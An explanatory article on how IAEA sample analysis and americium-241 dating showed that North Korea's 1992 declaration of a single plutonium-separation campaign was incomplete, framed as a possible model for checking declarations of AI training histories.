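# How IAEA Sample Analysis Contradicted North Korea's 1992 Plutonium Declaration, and What It Suggests for Checking AI Training Histories

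## What North Korea declared in May 1992

In May 1992 North Korea gave its first full account of its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. North Korean officials said that they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, a material used in some nuclear bombs, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste and dust in the plant. The samples did not match North Korea's account, and the agency concluded that there had been several operations. It could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and North Korea refused the inspections that might have settled the question.

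The case is a well-documented example of testing a declaration about past production against the traces that production leaves. The same task arises in artificial intelligence if a developer has to declare how it trained a model.

### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.71 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope whose nuclei split readily when slow neutrons strike them. Isotopes are variants of an element that differ in mass but behave alike chemically. Each split, or fission, releases heat and more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other uranium-235 nuclei, while others are absorbed by uranium-238 and turn it into uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then, over some days, into plutonium-239. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore makes plutonium in its fuel, whatever the reactor's purpose.

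While the fuel stays in the reactor, neutrons also strike the new plutonium. Most plutonium-239 nuclei that absorb a neutron split, but a minority become plutonium-240, and some of those absorb another neutron and become plutonium-241. The shares of these heavier isotopes grow the longer the fuel stays in. Bomb designers want little plutonium-240 because it splits spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too early. In *North Korean Plutonium Production*, a detailed early technical account of the case, Albright (1994) classes plutonium as weapons-grade when plutonium-240 and -242 together make up less than six or seven per cent of it. Plutonium-241 matters here because it decays into another element, americium-241, at a known rate.

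Engineers describe how hard a reactor has worked its fuel by the burn-up, the heat energy drawn from each tonne, in megawatt-days per tonne (MWd/t). Heat and plutonium both come from the same supply of neutrons, so burn-up is a guide to how much plutonium the fuel holds and also to its isotopic composition. For a gas-cooled graphite reactor of the North Korean type, Albright uses a conversion factor of about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium per megawatt-day, good to within about 10 per cent:

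plutonium (grams per tonne of fuel) ≈ 0.9 × burn-up (MWd/t)

Fuel with a burn-up of 400 MWd/t contains about 360 grams of plutonium per tonne. Albright estimates that a full core of about 48 tonnes would contain roughly 17 kilograms of plutonium at this burn-up, about 3 per cent of it plutonium-240. At 800 MWd/t, he estimates 33 kilograms, with 5.6 per cent plutonium-240. An analyst who measures the plutonium-240 share in a speck of plutonium can therefore work out the burn-up and the amount of plutonium in each tonne of fuel, but cannot tell from the isotopes how many tonnes went through the plant. Burn-up also varies within a core. Fuel in the centre can reach several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge, so a handful of rods may not match the average.

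To recover the plutonium, an operator must reprocess the fuel, which means chemically separating the plutonium from the uranium and from the fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split nuclei. Workers dissolve the rods, extract the plutonium from the solution and purify it. The process yields a small amount of plutonium, much more uranium, and several waste streams, ranging from the highly radioactive liquid that carries most of the fission products to weaker solutions left by purification and by rinsing the equipment. Some plutonium always ends up in the waste or sticks to the inside of the plant. Because the chemical steps barely distinguish one isotope from another, these traces have nearly the same isotopic composition as the plutonium product they were separated from.

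The waste is also much bulkier than the plutonium, a few kilograms of which take up no more room than a fist. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste (IAEA 1993).

A campaign is one continuous period of reprocessing a given lot of fuel. Plutonium and waste from a single campaign should match in age and composition.

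### The report and the visit

North Korea (officially the DPRK) joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 12 December 1985. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to accept IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material, and have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from Fischer's history of the agency. The agreement required an Initial Report listing all nuclear material subject to safeguards, which North Korea submitted on 4 May.

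Fischer writes that the report contained some surprises. Until then the IAEA had officially known of two installations, both under safeguards since 1977: the Soviet-supplied IRT research reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre north of Pyongyang, and a critical assembly, a very low-power device for studying chain reactions. The Initial Report added these:

- a 5 MWe reactor, in operation since 1986
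- a plant for making fuel rods
- a 50 MWe and a 200 MWe reactor, both under construction
- a "Radiochemical Laboratory"

The three added reactors were gas-graphite reactors, the type Britain used in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads. North Korea described them as power stations and named them for their electrical output. The 5 MWe reactor gave off about 25 megawatts of heat, and a reactor's heat output determines how much plutonium it makes.

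Sources differ on whether the list included the laboratory. *U.S. Group Tells of N. Korea A-Pledge*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that an American delegation from the Carnegie Endowment, which had just visited Pyongyang, believed North Korea had left the suspected reprocessing building off. Blix, whose agency received the list, told the Security Council that the laboratory was on it, and Fischer agrees. The delegation may have relied on an earlier list.

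Blix led an IAEA team around the country from 11 to 16 May, and the Radiochemical Laboratory was one of their first stops. He reported that the building, 180 metres long and six storeys high, was about 80 per cent complete, with only 40 per cent of the equipment in place. He said that once finished, it would without doubt be a reprocessing plant in the agency's terms. That same week, Li Sam Ro, head of North Korea's delegation at talks with Japan, told reporters in Beijing that the plutonium had come from "a small device for experimental purposes", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*.

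North Korean officials told the IAEA team that the metal casing of a few fuel rods in the 5 MWe reactor had failed during operation. They said the operators had removed those rods and the laboratory had reprocessed them in one campaign in the spring of 1990. They also said that virtually all the rest of the reactor's first load of fuel, about 7,700 rods, was still in the core. IPPNW (2023), the physicians' organisation against nuclear war, dates the removal of the damaged rods to a long reactor shutdown in 1989.

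This account is plausible on its face. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) explains that such fuel has a magnesium alloy casing that corrodes easily, and that operators typically reprocess the fuel soon after it leaves the core. Damaged rods would be an obvious choice for a first trial of a new plant.

The way North Korea's account had grown was harder to defend. Shortly before Blix arrived, a spokesman for North Korea's atomic energy ministry had told the Carnegie delegation of one damaged rod and "next to nothing" in plutonium. He had also said that the reactor ran only intermittently because of technical trouble. Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, had testified to Congress that it had run continuously for several years and that its spent fuel held enough plutonium for at least one bomb. Both claims depended on the reactor's operating history, and at this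 point the IAEA had only North Korea's word for it.

Officials also told Blix that, before the laboratory existed, their scientists had separated a little plutonium from fuel irradiated in the IRT reactor, using Soviet-supplied hot cells (shielded rooms with remote handling gear). Blix gave the date as 1975–77 and the quantity as a few grams. Albright gives the date as 1975 and the quantity as "grams", and adds that North Korea made this declaration orally. A fact sheet from the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organisation in Washington, calls the quantity minute. Because of this experiment, North Korea could point to a second, older source of plutonium-bearing waste when the IAEA later questioned the samples.

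Blix asked whether a pilot plant had come between the hot cells and the laboratory. Officials told him that the country had gone straight from an experiment yielding grams to an industrial-scale plant, and that they often worked this way. Albright reports that Western officials thought such a leap possible, though some suspected there was a pilot plant that nobody had found.

### How many grams

Published accounts of the 1990 campaign disagree on the figures. The IAEA treats such declarations as confidential. A British minister told Parliament in a written answer on 22 May 1992 that the agency was holding the details in confidence (Hansard, 1992). Outsiders have therefore had to rely on officials' remarks. The other detailed set of numbers comes from a blog post by the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis (Lewis, *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*).

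| | Albright | Lewis | Fischer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in the damaged rods | about 130 g | about 90 g | not given |
| Plutonium separated | about 90 g | 62 g | less than 100 g |
| Left in waste and equipment (by subtraction) | about 40 g | about 28 g | not given |
| Damaged rods | about 70 (his estimate) | 86 | not given |
| Date of the campaign | spring 1990 | March–May 1990 | 1990 |

Some of the disagreement is only rounding. Most summaries, including Albright's own, round his 90 grams up to "about 100 grams", and Fischer's "less than 100 grams" is consistent with either of the other two figures. The rod counts don't really conflict either, because Albright calculated his, while Lewis presents 86 as the number North Korea declared. Albright divided 130 grams by the plutonium he expected in each tonne of fuel to get about 450 kilograms of uranium, or some 70 rods of 6.2 kilograms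 each.

Albright and Lewis disagree about the 90 grams. Albright treats it as the plutonium the plant recovered, while Lewis treats it as the plutonium in the fuel that went in. Both pairs of numbers imply that the plant recovered about 69 per cent of the plutonium, which could be coincidence, or could mean that one account assigned figures to the wrong stages of the process. The weight of the fuel, about 530 kilograms for 86 rods, gives a rough check. If the rods held 130 grams of plutonium, that makes around 240 grams per tonne, within the range of roughly 200 to 300 that Albright's estimates imply for the reactor's fuel in 1989. If they held 90 grams, it would be around 170, a little below that range. This is only weak evidence that North Korea declared 130 grams in the fuel, because the damaged rods may not have been typical and the declaration may not have matched what they held.

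The choice between these figures hardly matters for the dispute that followed. On any of them, the declared plutonium was far too little for even a crude bomb, and the declared rods were about one per cent of the core.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspections under the new agreement began within weeks. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives their purpose as verifying the "correctness" of the Initial Report and assessing its "completeness". A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. For example, a state that has two lots of plutonium and accurately reports only one has made a correct but incomplete declaration.

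Before 1991 the agency had worked mostly on the first of these. After the Gulf War, Iraq, an NPT member under regular inspection, was found to have been running a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and partly close to them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that member states had implicitly asked the IAEA to make sure nobody misused known facilities and materials. Now they also wanted it to find facilities it did not know about, which is considerably harder. Fischer recalls the heavy criticism the agency took over Iraq, and he treats North Korea as an early trial of its new approaches, including finer sample analysis and satellite pictures from member states. Blix likewise credited the North Korean findings partly to stronger techniques and partly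 to better information.

Inspectors could check whether the Initial Report was complete as well as correct because its entries were physically linked. The declared history of the fuel rods determines, within limits, the composition of the plutonium in them. A single reprocessing campaign then produces plutonium and waste of matching composition and the same age. Even if the plutonium shown to inspectors weighed exactly what North Korea declared, waste that could not have come from the same fuel would mean that other plutonium existed, or had existed, that they had not seen.

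The method could have missed a separate hidden plant if North Korea had kept that plant's product and waste away from Yongbyon. Every declared item could then have agreed with every other, and the report would still have been incomplete. The Office of Technology Assessment says more generally that inspectors may be able to demonstrate a violation unambiguously but can never establish compliance for certain.

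A mismatch between a country's report and the IAEA's findings does not prove deceit either. Blix told the Security Council that errors in such reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. So when the first inconsistencies appeared in July 1992, the IAEA began by taking more samples and asking North Korea for operating records and explanations.

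## Taking the samples: what was collected and what each could show

At first the North Koreans helped the IAEA inspectors who came to take samples at Yongbyon. Blix told the Security Council that the teams received "much co-operation", according to the IAEA text of his briefing. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA inspector who worked in North Korea, said in a WFAE radio interview, *Former Weapons Inspector Weighs In On What It Would Take To Denuclearize* (2018), that the North Koreans were businesslike and kept exceptionally closely to whatever they had agreed, though inspectors could do nothing beyond it. The agency's standing as a neutral body also helped. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the United States would almost certainly not have been able to visit the facilities where the IAEA took samples.

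### Six inspections

The IAEA's 1993 report to its members counts six inspections up to January 1993 but gives exact dates for none of them. Together with Blix's briefing, it supports this sequence:

- 11–16 May 1992: Blix's official visit, before the inspections proper.
- May or June 1992: the first inspection begins. The report says May and Blix said June, which would fit a team that arrived late in May.
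- July 1992: the first inconsistencies emerge. The second inspection took place at some point between the first and early September.
- By 11 September 1992: the third inspection ends. On 11 and 14 September IAEA officials make brief visits to two sites that they suspect of holding waste.
- Autumn 1992: the fourth inspection brings more information, but the main inconsistencies remain.
- Between the fourth inspection and January 1993: the fifth inspection, which the report does not describe.
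- January 1993: the sixth team arrives soon after a visit by senior IAEA officials on 20–22 January. It spends nearly two weeks in discussions and leaves without a satisfactory explanation.

Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, told a Washington audience that the North Koreans had been almost friendly to the inspectors until the United States and South Korea revived their Team Spirit military exercise, and almost hostile afterwards. The inspectors had taken their most important samples by then.

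### What the inspectors collected

Most of the evidence came from the Radiochemical Laboratory. In his 1994 article, Albright lists separated plutonium, material caught in the equipment between the separation steps, and several types of waste. Inspectors also took swipe samples by using a cloth to wipe dust from the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets with built-in gloves where workers handled the purified plutonium. In a later talk, Albright also mentions swipes of other surfaces near the glove boxes.

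| Sample | Where it came from | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plutonium | The end of the process; North Korea presented less than 100 g | Isotope shares, and from them the burn-up of the fuel; time since purification | The operator chooses what to present, and a blend of several lots shows only their average |
| Liquid waste | Storage inside the laboratory compound | Isotope shares of the plutonium left behind; fission products, which point to burn-up and to the time since the fuel left the reactor | One tank can hold waste from several operations, and a small sample may miss solids that have settled |
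| Material held up in equipment | Equipment used in the separation steps | Composition of the plutonium before anyone could select or blend the product | Later fuel can flush out earlier residues or mix with them |
| Swipes inside glove boxes | Heavily contaminated inner surfaces at the end of the process | Traces of several batches, with americium-241 that shows when workers purified them | Dust from different batches mixes, and an average date may match none of them |
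| Swipes beside glove boxes | Surfaces in the surrounding area | Traces of leaked material, even after cleaning | Shoes, tools and moving air can bring in dust from elsewhere |

North Korea had the most control over the declared plutonium. It had less control over the waste and dust, because every batch that passed through the plant would have added to them.

The most radioactive waste was the hardest to sample. An IAEA official told Albright that the operators were willing to sample the waste stored at the site but were not technically prepared to do so. When inspectors asked for the liquid that carries most of the fission products, North Korean technicians had to improvise a way to collect it. North Korean officials told the IAEA that some of the operators received excessive doses of radiation as a result. Albright gives no dose figures and does not describe the procedure, so the claim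 rests on North Korea's word. It is believable, since the liquid is dangerous at close range and cannot be drawn safely without shielded sampling equipment.

The sample may not represent the whole tank, because the liquid was drawn through a makeshift opening, and the plant's own staff did the work. But tampering seems unlikely to explain the mismatch, since an operator who doctored a sample would presumably have made it agree with the declaration.

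### The method from Iraq

The IAEA had learned how much dust could reveal only a year earlier, in Iraq. Its inspectors searched the country's bombed nuclear sites and took samples in the summer of 1991. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002), by David Donohue, then head of the agency's clean laboratory, describes the results. Analysts found uranium whose isotopes matched no material Iraq had declared. Some of it contained so little uranium-235 that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method nobody was known to still be using. Further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose its enrichment programme.

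According to a later IAEA account, swipe sampling began with contaminated cloths from one of the destroyed Iraqi facilities. Analysts found uranium on them ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Stephan Vogt, who headed the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory, told the IAEA's writers that a nuclear facility is like a kitchen, where a speck always remains however much you clean.

Inspectors can also test soil, water and plants for traces, but Donohue explains that these samples usually come from some distance away, where the traces are much more dilute. Inside a building, an inspector can wipe the equipment itself and take several swipes from the same spot.

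### Measuring the traces

The samples from North Korea went to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and to affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States, which Albright does not name. Donohue's article is a detailed public guide to the methods as they stood ten years later. The agency built up its clean laboratory and its formal network of outside laboratories after the first Iraq inspections, so the analysts of 1992 probably had less sensitive instruments and fewer formal checks than he describes.

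Laboratories begin by measuring the gamma rays from a sample while it is still in its bag. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the measurement shows which fission products are present. Their proportions change with time because they decay at different rates. For example, half of the cerium-144 decays in less than a year, while half of the caesium-137 takes about 30 years to decay, so the ratio of cerium-144 to caesium-137 falls steadily after fuel leaves a reactor.

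To measure the isotopes of plutonium, chemists first dissolve the sample and separate the plutonium from everything else. Without this separation, the detector would count plutonium-241 and americium-241 together, because they have almost the same mass. The chemists then place the plutonium on a thin metal filament and heat it until atoms come off as ions, which carry an electric charge. A magnet bends the paths of the lighter ions more sharply than those of the heavier ones, and a detector counts the ions at each mass. After small corrections, the counts give the isotope shares. This method, thermal ionisation mass spectrometry, works on less than a billionth of a gram.

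Before the separation, the chemists add a known number of atoms of an isotope that is scarce in the sample. This tracer lets them work out the quantity of plutonium as well as its composition:

plutonium-239 atoms in the sample = tracer atoms added × measured ratio of plutonium-239 to tracer

If some of the solution is lost, the same fraction of the tracer is lost with it, so the ratio stays the same.

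Dissolving a whole swipe gives only an average. If the cloth picked up equal amounts of plutonium from two campaigns, one with 3 per cent plutonium-240 and the other with 5 per cent, the result would be 4 per cent, which matches neither campaign.

Particle analysis avoids this problem by examining grains of dust one at a time. An analyst presses a sticky carbon disc onto the cloth and puts the disc in an electron microscope. Heavy elements such as uranium and plutonium scatter the electron beam back strongly, so a computer can pick out the grains that contain them. A typical search takes four to six hours and covers a few square millimetres. The beam also makes each grain give off X-rays, whose energies identify the elements in it.

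According to Donohue, a plutonium particle one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across holds a few picograms (trillionths of a gram) of plutonium, or roughly ten billion atoms. The X-ray instrument can detect as little as a few femtograms (thousandths of a picogram) of americium in such a particle, or about one part in a thousand of the plutonium. The ratio of the two elements shows how long ago somebody last purified the plutonium.

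X-rays distinguish elements but not isotopes, so this instrument cannot measure the share of plutonium-240. Analysts measure isotopes in single grains with secondary ion mass spectrometry, in which a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particle and a mass spectrometer sorts them. Donohue describes its use mainly for uranium and says that most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of atoms counted for the rarest isotope. The relative error in a count of N atoms is about 1/√N, so the error is about 10 per cent for 100 counts and about 1 per cent for 10,000.

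### Guarding against stray dust

A laboratory sensitive enough to detect a picogram of plutonium would also detect that amount if an inspector carried it in on a sleeve. The IAEA therefore prepares its sampling kits in a clean room. Each kit contains two pairs of latex gloves and six to ten sealed cotton swipes. Inspectors open the swipes only at the place they are about to sample, then seal the used ones in an inner packet and an outer bag. According to Donohue, inspectors keep the kits and samples under their control throughout to prevent both tampering and contamination.

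The agency tests its laboratories too. It sends them unmarked blanks, which should contain nothing, and cloths with a known amount of added material, mixed in with the real samples. Plutonium on a blank points to contamination, and a laboratory that finds nothing on a treated cloth is missing real traces. Different laboratories also measure duplicate swipes from the same location. If a result appears to contradict a state's declaration, the laboratory rechecks it, and the agency can analyse stored samples or send inspectors for new ones. Donohue told an IAEA writer that the agency does not base final conclusions on a single particle, and that he would expect more than five if somebody had worked with uranium or plutonium at the site.

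Environmental sampling is now routine for the IAEA. The agency's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* reports that inspectors collected more than 470 samples in 2021 and that 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 per cent of them.

Stray dust from outside is a weak objection to the North Korean results, even if the checks of 1992 were looser. The samples of declared plutonium and waste were far larger than specks on a cloth, and the key swipes came from the heavily contaminated insides of the glove boxes. Mixing inside the plant is a more serious objection. North Korea itself gave this explanation, saying that waste from its 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste.

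### Did North Korea expect this?

Albright said in 2000 that he thought the North Koreans "were caught by surprise" by such advanced techniques. He also thought the IAEA's traditional methods might have missed the discrepancies.

Demetrius Perricos directed inspection operations in Iraq and later took charge of the North Korean case. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training transcript from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, he recalls that the North Koreans readily agreed whenever inspectors asked to take a smear, or swipe, because they did not know what the agency could learn from it. He says the techniques had arrived so quickly that the IAEA had not had time to report what they could do. His colleague Rich Hooper points out that North Korea accepted the swipes voluntarily, two years before they became obligatory. Donohue's article says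 they became a regular inspection measure in 1996, but on either date North Korea could have refused them in 1992. If its officials were as careful about the limits of each agreement as Heinonen remembers, their consent suggests that they saw little risk in the swipes.

All this testimony comes from the inspectors' side or from analysts close to it, and Perricos was still working on Iraq when the dispute began. The science was also not entirely secret, since the *IAEA Bulletin*, the agency's own magazine, carried an article on the analysis of samples from Iraq in its first issue of 1992. North Korea may also have seen some of the risk from waste, even if it did not see the risk from dust. A US official told Albright that the country had camouflaged two suspected waste sites shortly before the inspections began, although Blix said one of them was covered in the autumn, after the first inconsistencies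 had appeared.

North Korean officials probably expected inspectors to weigh and analyse the plutonium, and perhaps to look at the waste, but did not foresee that inspectors could use residues in the glove boxes to date the work done there. Their later behaviour fits this. When Blix asked at the end of November 1992 for a visit to the suspected waste sites that would include sampling, the minister for atomic energy and his officials replied that sampling on such a visit would not be "normal".

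## Dating the plutonium from its americium

North Korea had declared a single reprocessing campaign at the Radiochemical Laboratory, in the spring of 1990. The IAEA could check this date because purified plutonium accumulates americium, which reprocessing largely removes. If that campaign had produced all the purified plutonium in the plant, all of it should have been a little over two years old in the summer of 1992.

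### From americium to an age

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Irradiated fuel already contains some americium when it arrives at a reprocessing plant, but reprocessing sends most of it into the waste with the fission products. Freshly purified plutonium therefore contains almost none, and the americium starts to build up again. An age calculated from americium is the time since the plutonium was last purified, not since the reactor made it.

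Albright sets out the calculation in a sidebar to his 1994 article. Let y be the amount of plutonium-241 in a sample on the day of the analysis, and x the amount of americium-241. If purification left no americium, all of x was once plutonium-241, so the sample started with x + y of it. The same fraction of any remaining plutonium-241 decays in each equal stretch of time, so after t years:

y = (x + y) e^(−λt)

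Here λ is the decay constant, equal to 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the half-life. Solving for t gives the age:

t = −(1/λ) ln[y / (x + y)]

Subtracting t from the date of the analysis, not the date of sampling, gives the date of purification, because americium keeps building up in a sealed sample bag. The age depends only on the ratio of x to y, so a swipe that picks up twice as much dust gives the same age.

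The formula leaves out the decay of americium-241. The isotope's half-life is more than 430 years (Albright gives an older figure of 458), so including this decay would change a calculated age of three years by only two or three days.

Albright used a half-life of 13.2 years for plutonium-241, which is shorter than modern measurements give. *A new evaluation of the half-life of 241Pu* (Wellum and colleagues, 2009) draws on measurements spanning 30 years and recommends 14.325 ± 0.024 years, at roughly 95 per cent confidence. The US National Isotope Development Center's product sheet *Plutonium-241* (2024) gives 14.329 years.

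With the modern value, λ is about 0.0484 per year. Americium then makes up 4.7 per cent of the original plutonium-241 after one year, 9.2 per cent after two and 13.5 per cent after three. For example, a chemist who finds 92 parts of americium to 908 parts of plutonium-241 calculates:

t = −(1/0.0484) × ln(908/1,000) ≈ 2.0 years

With Albright's half-life, the same measurement gives an age of 1.84 years. The difference of about 0.16 years, or eight weeks, could move the calculated date of a purification from December into the following year. It could not make one campaign look like three, because a wrong half-life changes every age by the same proportion. Albright does not say whether the IAEA's laboratories used his figure.

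The isotope centre's stock shows how much americium can build up. According to the product sheet, the material is about 71 per cent plutonium and 29 per cent americium by weight, and 61 per cent of the plutonium is plutonium-241. If these figures all refer to the same date and the last purification removed all the americium, that purification took place between ten and eleven years earlier.

### How well a laboratory could do this

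A moderately precise measurement is enough to distinguish plutonium purified in one year from plutonium purified in the next. At an age of two years, an error of 10 per cent in the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 shifts the result by about ten weeks. The uncertainty that Wellum and colleagues give for the half-life adds only about a day, so the half-life is now a negligible source of error for plutonium this young. Doubts about an age are more likely to concern whether the sample is a mixture, whether purification was complete, and whether anything has disturbed the ratio since.

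The small amount of americium made the plutonium difficult to date in 1992. Albright expected plutonium-241 to make up less than 0.5 per cent of North Korea's plutonium, because the fuel had a low burn-up. After two years, americium would then be less than one part in 2,000 of the plutonium.

This probably ruled out dating single grains by their X-rays. Even the instrument Donohue described ten years later needed about one part americium in a thousand. With the full 0.5 per cent of plutonium-241, a micrometre-sized grain would have taken four to five years to build up that much.

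Albright calls the IAEA's method particle analysis and says it could detect several femtograms of plutonium. But measuring the trace of americium in plutonium takes far more material than detecting the plutonium, so the dates more likely came from larger amounts, which the heavily contaminated glove boxes could easily have supplied. A larger amount is more likely to contain dust from several batches.

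### What happens when batches mix

Suppose a swipe picks up plutonium purified one year ago and plutonium purified three years ago, with equal amounts of original plutonium-241 from each. The average americium content is 9.1 per cent, halfway between 4.7 per cent for the newer plutonium and 13.5 per cent for the older. The formula gives an age of 1.98 years, which no laboratory is likely to distinguish from a true age of two years.

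An equal mixture of plutonium from 1989 and 1991, measured in the summer of 1992, would have appeared to date from 1990, the year North Korea had declared, so a single average from the glove boxes could have seemed to confirm a false declaration. The IAEA needed separate samples from places where the batches had not mixed completely.

The table gives the calculated results for several pure and mixed samples analysed in mid-1992. The proportions are shares of the original plutonium-241. Plutonium from fuel with a higher burn-up contains more of this isotope per gram, so it affects the average more than the same weight of plutonium from fuel with a lower burn-up.

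| Material in the sample | Americium, as a share of original plutonium-241 | Apparent age | Apparent year of purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one year old | 4.7% | 1.0 years | 1991 |
| All two years old | 9.2% | 2.0 years | 1990 |
| All three years old | 13.5% | 3.0 years | 1989 |
| Half one year old, half three years old | 9.1% | 2.0 years | 1990 |
| One quarter one year old, three quarters three years old | 11.3% | 2.5 years | around the turn of 1989–90 |
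| 91% two years old, 9% seventeen years old | 13.4% | 3.0 years | 1989 |

A mixture's apparent age always falls between the ages of its youngest and oldest parts. Mixing can therefore make the ages of different samples look closer together, but it cannot spread them beyond the true range. If one swipe gave a date of 1989 and another gave 1991, some plutonium in the plant dated from 1989 or earlier and some from 1991 or later.

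The last row of the table bears on North Korea's claim that waste from its 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Plutonium from 1975 would have been about 17 years old when the IAEA took its samples, and more than half of its plutonium-241 would have decayed into americium. A small amount of this older plutonium in dust from 1990 could therefore make the dust appear to date from 1989.

North Korea would still have to explain how the old plutonium got into the glove boxes, because according to Albright, its scientists had done the 1975 work at a different facility, the Isotope Production Laboratory. Old plutonium also could not explain an apparent date of 1991, because a mixture of plutonium from 1975 and 1990 cannot appear more recent than 1990.

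### Who reported 1989, 1990 and 1991

Albright writes that americium in the glove-box swipes pointed to distinct separation efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991. In his sidebar he is slightly more cautious, calling the measurements "consistent with" separations in those years. He does not give the measured ratios, the number of swipes or the margins of error, so readers cannot repeat the calculation.

The IAEA's published report of April 1993 does not date the campaigns. Fischer's history, which the agency published, says only that the analyses showed "several" of them. So the agency publicly supported the finding of more than one campaign, but the three years given for the campaigns come from people outside it.

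The journalist Mark Hibbs had reported on the dating more than a year before Albright's article appeared. His story in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* on 1 March 1993 had the headline "Isotopics Show Three North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns since 1975". The headline could mean three campaigns after the 1975 separation, or three in all, with 1975 as the first.

Leventhal and Dolley (1994), in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, favour the first reading. Both worked at the Nuclear Control Institute, a public-interest group concerned with the spread of nuclear weapons. They cite Hibbs's article for at least three separations at Yongbyon, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Elsewhere in the paper, they say North Korea had admitted the 1975 separation. If they reported Hibbs correctly, his three campaigns were the same as Albright's.

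Later counts of North Korea's plutonium separations differ mainly in whether they include the one in 1975. In *How Much Plutonium Could Have been Produced in the DPRK IRT Reactor?*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, Dreicer (2000) counts at least four. North Korea had admitted those of 1975 and 1990, and Dreicer infers those of 1989 and 1991 from the americium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea Nuclear Overview* counts three and leaves out 1975.

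These accounts agree on the years, but they are not all independent. Leventhal and Dolley relied on Hibbs, while Dreicer and NTI wrote after the three years had become the standard account. Hibbs and Albright probably both got their information from officials who knew the laboratory results. The public evidence for these years therefore consists of one or two reports of unpublished measurements.

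The accounts also differ on which samples gave the dates. Leventhal and Dolley write that in July 1992 the IAEA compared the plutonium North Korea had handed over with material from the plant's hot cells. Albright says the evidence came from the glove boxes. Albright's account fits the chemistry better, because material from the earlier stages of separation may still contain americium from the fuel, which would make the plutonium look too old. The IAEA may well have measured both and relied on the glove-box samples for the dates.

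### How many campaigns the dates require

Three apparent dates can come from only two campaigns, because a blend of older and newer dust can produce the middle date, as the equal mixture shows. But North Korea had declared the 1990 campaign, so inspectors needed the swipes only to establish the other two.

The true number of campaigns could also be higher. Two campaigns a few months apart would be hard to tell from one, especially if their dust had mixed, and a campaign that left no recognisable residue would not show up. Leventhal and Dolley's wording, "at least three", is therefore safer than "three".

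Workers can also purify the same plutonium twice. If they had put product from the 1990 campaign through the last purification steps again in 1991, they would have removed the americium, which would then have begun to build up again. Traces of this work would date from 1991, even though the plant had processed no new fuel. None of these accounts reports that North Korea said this happened, and it would not explain the 1989 date. Still, it means that a 1991 date shows purification in that year but only suggests a new campaign.

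The dates also don't indicate how much plutonium a campaign produced, since one that produced a few grams could leave residue of the same age as one that produced several kilograms.

### Leftover americium

The formula assumes that purification removed all the americium. If some remained, the plutonium looks older than it is. Let r be the ratio of leftover americium to plutonium-241 just after purification. The result then becomes:

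apparent age = true age + (1/λ) ln(1 + r)

The error stays the same however long the sample is kept. If the leftover americium equals 1 per cent of the plutonium-241, the plutonium appears about eleven weeks older than it is. At 5 per cent, it appears a year older, so plutonium from 1990 would appear to date from 1989.

Residual americium equal to 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 would have been a lot. Plutonium-241 takes several neutron captures to make, so most of it forms late in the fuel's time in the reactor. In fuel that left the core during the 1989 shutdown and reached the plant in the spring of 1990, the plutonium-241 would on average have been at most about two years old. By the formula, the americium in that fuel would have been no more than about 10 per cent of the plutonium-241, so the plant would have had to leave roughly half of the americium in the product. This rough estimate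 suggests very poor purification, even for a plant on its first run.

Forensic laboratories can check for leftover americium by also dating the plutonium from its other decay products. Plutonium-240, for example, decays into uranium-236. If purification removed all the americium and uranium, the two ages should agree. A disagreement is a sign that some americium or uranium remained.

This check would have been very difficult on the Yongbyon swipes. Only about 0.02 per cent of plutonium-240 decays in two years, and a reprocessing plant contains a lot of uranium from dissolved fuel, which also includes uranium-236. A speck of that uranium on the cloth could easily contain more uranium-236 than the plutonium had produced.

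Leftover americium can only make plutonium look older. It might explain an apparent purification date of 1989, but it cannot make plutonium purified in 1990 appear to date from 1991.

### The solvents in the glove boxes

Albright raises another way the dates could be wrong. Workers converted plutonium from a nitrate solution into solid plutonium oxide in the glove boxes, then cleaned the insides with solvents. If a solvent dissolved a larger share of one element than of the other, it would have changed their ratio in the remaining dust. Removing more of the americium would make the dust look younger, and removing more of the plutonium would make it look older.

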